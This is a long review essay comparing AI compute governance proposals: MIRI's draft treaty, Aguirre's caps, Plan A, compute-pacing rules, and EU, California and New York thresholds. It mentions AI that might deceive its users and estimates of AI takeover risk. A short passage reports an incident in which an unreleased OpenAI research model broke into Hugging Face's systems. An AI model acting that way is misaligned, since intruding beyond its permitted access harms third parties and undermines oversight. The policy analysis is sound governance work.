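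The book's treaty went further, restricting any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November articles cover only work that would "significantly" improve general models or "dramatically" reduce the compute they need. But the commentary still calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Many small improvements can add up to a large one, so the narrower wording could allow much of the progress the authors want to stop.

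Governments have controlled information before. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. The law is still in force, though the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. A similar law for AI would be harder to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and experiments need only computers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and one industry executive said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could interview many of these people and keep track of where they worked.

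*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for enforcing such rules. Some are already used in other fields. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and a similar scheme could reward people who exposed a secret laboratory. Other measures are newer, such as having an AI read a company's code and report only signs of banned research, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. Both sides would have to trust that AI, and someone would have to check that the company had shown it all the code.

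The same paper contains the best evidence against the plan. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone own that many chips unsupervised, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. Many promising ideas fail in larger models, so researchers would eventually need more compute to test their ideas, which would make the researchers easier to catch. Scher also expects most people to obey the law and guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

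That guess is plausible for companies, which need investors and customers, but less convincing for a secret government programme, which could protect its researchers from prosecution. It is uncertain whether the restrictions would slow efficiency gains enough to keep a fixed threshold useful, but without them the threshold would have to keep falling.

### Two vetoes and the use of force

Under the draft, China could veto inspections of its own sites, which is a serious problem. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. But the council must be unanimous to issue that order. China could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The book's treaty avoided this problem by requiring only a majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no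 right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that nobody has ever used the procedure.

The veto also affects the thresholds. The technical body's director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A country that benefited from the old limit could therefore restore it by withholding approval.

In practice, each government would depend on its own intelligence, and a refusal to allow an inspection would count as evidence. The draft also lets a member act without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. The member should normally start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it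 was attacking and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

These powers extend to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to armed attack, and training a model is not usually considered one. They reply that governments would act anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, written rules at least set some limits and make clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

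The threat is credible against a small country with one large data centre, but much less so between the United States and China, where an air strike could start a nuclear war. Their agreement would depend mainly on each government continuing to believe that superintelligence would be a disaster for its own country.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its supervised chips and its chipmaking equipment. Miotti's treaty requires only six months' notice. But a government that had decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up the chips it needed. The paper mentions stronger options, such as remote switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leaves them out of the agreement.

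### The costs and the strongest objections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the drawbacks of its proposal. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The agreement would also give governments tools they could use for repression, such as central control of computing and lists of researchers to watch.

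On the last point, the authors reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. For someone who thinks it is unlikely or decades away, the agreement would mean more surveillance now to prevent a danger that might never come.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as many people would prefer. They say there may be no clear warning, and that delay makes the agreement harder to enforce as more chips spread and governments build secret facilities. They also object to a related proposal to pause only briefly and use AI to do the safety research. They doubt that AI weak enough to be safe could solve the problem, and AI strong enough to solve it might deceive its users. Whether AI can safely do this research is probably the deepest disagreement between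 supporters and critics of the plan. If moderately advanced AI can do useful safety work, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would needlessly prevent people from building better research assistants.

Another objection to the draft is that countries outside the agreement would keep developing frontier AI. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter such projects even if some countries didn't join. That seems right for now because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. Taiwan, its most important link, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

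The hardest objection concerns existing models. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, its authors thought that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement began. A company could then obey every limit on training while using thousands of copies of an old model to look for better algorithms on supervised chips. Inspectors would have to monitor the models' work or allow the chips to run only approved models. Either measure would intrude on ordinary users far more than a rule about training, and would weaken the draft's main offer to countries that join, which is that they can keep using the AI they have.

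Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest that countries start with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 fits one of the early steps. But each year spent on these steps would add more capable models to the stock that the agreement leaves in use.

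## Keep the Future Human and Plan A: limits beyond training

A limit on training does not control what a company does with a model afterwards. This is also the hardest objection to MIRI's draft. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says that using more compute to run a model can make it more capable, which could undermine rules based on training compute.

Two proposals go beyond limits on training. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025, Chapter 8) would also limit how fast an AI system may run. Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would put nearly all AI chips under joint American and Chinese supervision. The group's later posts propose limiting how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable.

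### A cap on size and a cap on speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and regulate existing general-purpose AI. He thinks a prohibition between rivals needs limits that leave little to argue about. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of any AI system.

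The first cap is a thousand times higher than the ban in MIRI's draft. When Aguirre published it in February 2025, nobody had trained a model that large. The second cap equals the top speed of 100,000 H100s. Dividing one by the other gives:

**10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days**

The fastest permitted system would need 116 days to complete the largest permitted training run at full speed, or 289 days at 40% utilisation. Aguirre would also make developers report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s). A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would also take 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

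The caps also limit how long an AI can work alone, because the total includes the operations used to run the model. An AI trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that then runs at top speed, feeding each result into its next step, would use up its allowance in 58 days. At a tenth of that speed, it could continue for about 19 months. If a person makes a significant change to what the AI is working on, its earlier steps no longer count toward the total.

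It is less clear how the speed cap applies to a chatbot with millions of users. Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, but most conversations on a cluster are unrelated. If the whole cluster counts, no company could serve a model from more than 100,000 H100s in one place. If only connected work counts, inspectors would have to know which copies of a model were sharing results, which is much harder to see from outside than the number of chips.

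### Counting every operation behind an answer

The counting rules in Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* are the broadest of any proposal so far. They include every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, from preparing the data to training, fine-tuning and running the model. Experiments that people looked at and threw away do not count, as in Erben and colleagues' method.

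Fine-tuning compute adds to the original model's total, so a developer could not split a large job into small ones that each count from zero. MIRI's draft would allow such splitting. The rules also cover distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. If the large model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^24, the small one counts as 6.01 × 10^26.

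These rules would be hard to apply literally. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, and developers use AI to write their training code. Both affect the finished model, so the compute used to produce them would count under the rules unless a person had significantly changed the result. Nobody could trace all of that compute. Aguirre wants a standards body to write a detailed technical standard, which would have to exclude most of it.

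### Closing the gate

Aguirre calls his plan a "gate closure" and gives an example in four steps:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. American diplomats urge other countries to do the same and warn that the pause may end if they refuse.
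2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers must add controls to their products, and any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission to keep computing. Whoever holds the chips reports how much computation they perform.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip holders report to this agency as well as to their own governments. Countries that stay out face export controls, while members can get technical help.
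4. The chips begin to report directly to the agency. It agrees limits with the member states, which give them legal force, and can lower the cap as algorithms improve or raise it if developers can prove their systems safe.

The first step only stops training runs larger than any that existed when Aguirre wrote. That makes it easier to accept than a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but models could become much more capable before they reached the cap. As worded, the request also would not cover a foreign company that used TSMC's Taiwanese chips and did no business in America.

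Below the caps, Aguirre bases the need for a training licence on the AI's autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means matching human experts. A developer must register a model before training it if the model is strong in two of these. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must first approve the developer's safety and security plan. The developer therefore has to predict a model's abilities before training, which MIRI argues nobody can do reliably.

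Aguirre's other safeguard is liability. Companies would be liable for any harm from highly capable, general and autonomous AI, even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid this stricter rule by showing that its model was narrow, weak or well below the compute caps. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. Courts could apply these rules before a regulator existed. Liability would do little to deter a company that expected superintelligence to make it too powerful to sue.

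### Chips that stop without permission

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce the licensing rule. In most licensing schemes, a company that trains without a licence breaks the law, but its computers still work. In his proposal, each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages and would have permission to perform a set amount of computation. After using that up, the chip would request more from a remote "governor" and would stop if the request were denied.

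By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but a chip could require signatures from several governors, so that no government could switch it on alone. Other features could restrict which chips may connect to one another, or check a chip's location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within one millisecond must be less than about 150 kilometres from the sender.

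A meter alone cannot enforce the 10^27 FLOP cap, because it shows how much a chip has computed but not for which model. To solve this, Aguirre proposes "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. Inspectors could then add up the compute used to train one model across several sites.

### Plan A: nearly every chip in an inspected data centre

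The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The group's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the Plan A scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, so factories sell only to licensed customers. They then use sales records and other evidence to locate existing chips, and the project estimates they could find 98.5% of them. Finally, they move the chips into licensed data centres, and each country's auditors can inspect the other's data centres.

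Plan A has no fixed training threshold. Existing companies keep training AI under a ceiling on its abilities, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. Later in the scenario, governments also limit the growth of computing power so that the economy doubles no more than once a year. They do this through a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell permits.

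Each country would regulate its own companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, training centres would publish their methods and research, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. This deals with Carlsmith's concern about secrets, since foreign inspectors would learn little that was not already public, but the leading company would give up its lead.

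Plan A also uses chips that need permission to keep running, but the permission comes from the rival country. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. Each side could also build its new data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If the deal collapsed, neither side could race ahead with the computing power it had gained while the deal was in force.

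*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but has almost no procedures for making decisions. This omission is serious because the capability ceiling has to rise many times. If both governments must agree each time, either could block an increase. If they disagreed about how capable a model was, they would have no number to settle the dispute. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5–20%.

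### How much compute may go to research

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed on 5 August with rules that one country could adopt alone:

| Option | Limit on the company | What auditors check |
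|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training; all compute goes to customers or sits idle | How the company uses its chips |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | The same, and whether the safety work is public |
| Older models | Only AI trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models work on research |
| Risk limit | For example, below 1% existential risk a month | The company's safety measures and plans |

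The project would usually start with the pause. As auditors gained experience, it would move to a harder option, either the minimum shares or the rule on older models.

Under the minimum shares, only 5% of compute would remain for other research. Unlike Aguirre, the project wants companies to do more inference, because chips that answer customers' questions are not training the next model. The two ideas are compatible, since Aguirre's cap targets a single very fast system, not millions of separate users. But a customer could secretly produce training data for the company, so the company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on its customers' conversations.

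The risk limit fits the purpose best but is the easiest to get wrong. In the project's figure, three companies each have a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover, so their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 66%. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows, or the extra time will raise the total risk.

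In November the project narrowed its advice to one cap and one measurement, an audited report of how a company uses its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add a cap on the share of its compute that a company can spend on making AI more capable. In their example, the cap lowers that share from about two thirds to a fifth. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay is too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

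A cap on shares of compute also weakens as companies buy chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would, after just over two years, equal two thirds of what the company started with. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard cap on total research compute, which would not rise as companies added chips.

Auditing is another weak point. Companies would log each job's chip-hours, purpose, user and model, and an independent auditor would check the log. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%.

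Cutting capability research may also matter less than the project expects. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability work. In one version of Gan's economic model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and taking compute from customers early on reduces this to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator in the model must meet a deadline for every new ability, so the result may not apply to the much longer delay in Plan A.

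By December the project also wanted stricter limits within the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to reach a deal with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

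### Phones, laptops and gaming chips

Plan A does not cover ordinary devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less does not contain one. Alexander discusses linking many weaker chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). The largest successful training run spread across multiple sites had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

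This could change if AI made the economy grow much faster. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A would introduce tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both. On current trends, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. There is some precedent for restricting chips in this way. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* reports that Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some of its consumer graphics chips, though it could stop doing so if consumer chips were the only ones it could sell to China.

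Aguirre's rules would apply to small machines sooner, because they depend on a fixed computing speed. He estimates that a cluster at his reporting level cost about $5 million in 2025, and cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same cluster would cost about $140,000 by 2035, which many small companies could afford. Aguirre accepts that his system would cover ever smaller clusters and might eventually cover single chips.

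### Is it mass surveillance?

One of the most common objections to Plan A was that tracking every AI chip would create a global surveillance state. Alexander answers that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines in the United States, which require factories, buyers and the places that hold the product to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and sometimes cause shortages, but few people would call them dystopian. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that chip making would go from an average level of regulation to being one of the most tightly regulated industries.

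He also argues that people already accept similar measures. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chip makers to check their customers' identities and to prove that those customers did the same with their own customers. The chip makers must also certify the physical security of their customers' customers, so that nobody can steal the chips. But he describes these rules as part of a decision to sell certain chips to China, so they are a better precedent for controlling exports than for inspecting every American data centre. OpenAI's staff already review some alarming conversations and consider whether to tell the police, whereas Plan A would stop companies from keeping consumers' chats.

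Alexander admits that the plan would restrict freedom. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new models that anyone can download. To compensate, Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build similar models. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

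Aguirre's reply works well against the fear that officials would search people's laptops, but it is weaker on government power and customers' privacy. He concedes that, within a country, chip licensing looks much like nationalising computation, because it gives the government so much control over how people use it. A government that can switch off a company's chips could use that power against its opponents, and the rules for medicines give it no comparable power. Customers' privacy depends on how inspectors check the data centres. The AI Futures Project itself warns that devices for monitoring a data centre's network could expose users' data if carelessly designed.

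### How far the hardware had come

Another objection is that much of the necessary technology does not yet exist at scale. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the relevant chips already had the features needed for a first version. He pointed out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely and that Intel sells processors with functions it can unlock later. But a phone's owner wants the lock to work, whereas a government that wanted to break an agreement would have its engineers take the chips apart.

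For this reason, much of the work in 2026 was on devices outside the chips. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, from about August, reports that researchers roughly agree on a basic design. The data centre's operator declares what its chips are doing, and the other side checks the declaration with its own equipment, so neither has to trust the other's chips. MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that uses network taps to copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of the work on computers with no outside connection.

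These devices were still at an early stage. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, from about June, leaves open whether the copied signals would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, while Aguirre's speed cap corresponds to 100,000 H100s. In July, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that equipment for restricting existing data centres to inference was partly under way but needed more work.

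Alexander expected the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A network tap can reveal forbidden training but cannot stop it. Chips that obey a rival's signal could stop it, but Alexander notes that they may not be ready in time, in which case the two countries would have to use cruder kill switches.

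The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If the two countries agreed to slow down before the verification devices were ready, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

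## Compute thresholds and permissions in existing law

Governments already impose legal duties based on training compute, though much milder ones than the treaty proposals would. The European Union, California and New York require developers above a threshold to report to an authority, manage the risks of their models, or both, but none of them requires permission to train.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
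|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety and transparency duties, heavier for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute | Safety and reporting duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
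| US Treasury investment rule | 10^25 FLOP | Ban on certain American investments in Chinese AI companies | In force since January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the United States chose different thresholds without explaining why. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is over the European threshold but well under California's. The Treasury rule and the revoked order also set lower thresholds for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10^24 and 10^23 FLOP), presumably because a fairly small model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen.

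### What the European threshold triggers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer reached it. The developer can begin training without waiting for the Commission to reply.

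A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, though the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. Since the Act defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, the developer could succeed by arguing that its model has fallen behind the frontier. It could not succeed by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission treats those as part of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore works much as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a first filter that officials can correct in both directions.

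For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

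The power to restrict a model's sale resembles the pause in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but it covers the European market, and a developer could keep training elsewhere. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market.

An incident in July 2026 showed why that exception matters. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later found that an unreleased research model had the broadest confirmed role. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover some models that stay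 inside a company. A training licence would avoid that legal question because it applies before anyone decides whether to release the model.

### Who can change the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act. It had not done so by early 2026, when Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn wrote their comparison.

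A less important threshold has changed faster. The guidelines use it to indicate which models count as general-purpose, and developers above it must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft put this threshold at about 10^22 FLOP. The final version, published three months after the consultation opened, raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained that the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research nonprofits, which it did not think the law should target. A threshold that appears only in non-binding guidance can evidently change tenfold in a few months.

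Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the main threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would prefer a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the models above the European threshold were a subset of those.

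Raising the threshold once would help only briefly. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half, and as many models would soon exceed a threshold of 10^26 as exceeded 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run.

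This advice conflicts with the treaty proposals, under which thresholds are expected to fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But the AI Office has a limited staff, and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, which are both reasons to raise it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to study the newest models needs a threshold that rises with the frontier, while a treaty meant to keep a certain ability out of everyone's hands needs one that falls. Countries that adopted the EU's threshold in a treaty would have to agree on its purpose first, or they would disagree at every review.

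### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties than smaller ones, and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic supported the law and called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of covered models by 1 January 2027.

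The state's previous attempt, SB 1047, would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, adds a cost test. A model must have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that compute must have cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to pass both tests. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, as in the study that Aguirre cites, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP two years later. The cost test therefore raises the effective threshold automatically. This keeps small companies out of the law's reach, but it would be a serious flaw in a treaty,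 because increasingly powerful models would fall below the threshold without anyone deciding to allow them.

### Counting the compute behind one model

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the counting rules. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It trains a copy of the model on computer code with another 10^24 FLOP and merges the two by averaging their parameters. Some of the training data is synthetic: a larger model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, writes a hundred solutions to each of many practice problems, and the company keeps the best ten for each. Writing all the solutions takes 10^24 FLOP. The company also spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on abandoned experiments.

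| Work | FLOP | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | EU guidelines | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the merged copy on code | 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 10^24 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the larger model | 5 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
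| Abandoned experiments | 2 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **7 × 10^24** | **9.5 × 10^24** | **1.05 × 10^25** | **6.05 × 10^25** |

The same model is below the European threshold under two sets of rules and above it under the other two. Erben and colleagues leave out the synthetic data because a company could reuse it for other models, as it could human-written text. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission counts the 90 discarded solutions as well as the ten kept, because the company could not have chosen the best ten without generating the rest.

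The EU rules leave the company some ways to stay below the threshold. For example, the Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. If the company published its practice problems and solutions, its total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have to notify anyone. Publishing them would also help its competitors, which may be enough to deter it.

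The company could also make an honest mistake. The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP would meet that standard for this model, even though the true figure is over the threshold. The Commission lets developers choose one method, but Erben and colleagues would have them estimate compute from both the chips and the model and report the geometric mean, because the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average in their data. Erben and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the Act allows officials to check a figure against a cloud company's records.

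Distillation makes the biggest difference, because counting the larger model's training raises the total almost sixfold. The Commission understandably leaves it out, since otherwise every small model that learned from a frontier model would count as one too. But Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that distillation can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the compute. The RAISE Act handles this more neatly by covering any model distilled from one that meets both of its tests, however little compute the new model took. A treaty could copy that rule without tracing the compute behind every dataset, although inspectors would still need to know which models' outputs a developer had used.

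The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", an exclusion that covers most ordinary research. Developers now use AI for much of that research. If AI agents run the experiments and write the improved training code, it is debatable whether humans have learned the lessons, so the exclusion might not apply. Counting all of that compute could push many models over the threshold, but ignoring it would leave out a growing part of what makes them capable.

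### When another company modifies the model

The EU guidelines count everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 35 times the amount at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban post-training altogether. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

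The Commission chose a proportional rule because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would make it harder to adapt large models. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as preparation for the future.

The EU rule's threshold of a third of the original training compute seems far too high for detecting changes in ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic mathematics problems, using about 2% of its original training compute, less than a sixteenth of what would trigger the rule. The model's score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68%. This was a narrow skill in a small model, so it does not prove that a similar effort would make a frontier model dangerous. Still,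 a treaty would need a much lower limit on post-training, or inspectors would have to test modified models directly.

### Permission without a compute threshold

In June 2026 the American government began to require permission to release some models, though not to train them, and it did not use a compute threshold. That month's executive order called for a "voluntary framework" of reviews and states that it creates no mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing anyway, because it relied on no existing statute and Congress had passed no new one.

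On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

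The restrictions on Anthropic ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the government first allowed Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. It then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

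Officials acted because they feared what people could do with the models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Focusing on abilities has an advantage over a compute threshold, since a small model with dangerous abilities would attract the same attention as a large one.

The disadvantages are also clear. The order arrived after Anthropic had trained and released the models. Export controls govern who may receive a model, so they would not have stopped the company from training a more capable one. Anthropic also had no published standard that it could have tried to meet in advance. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

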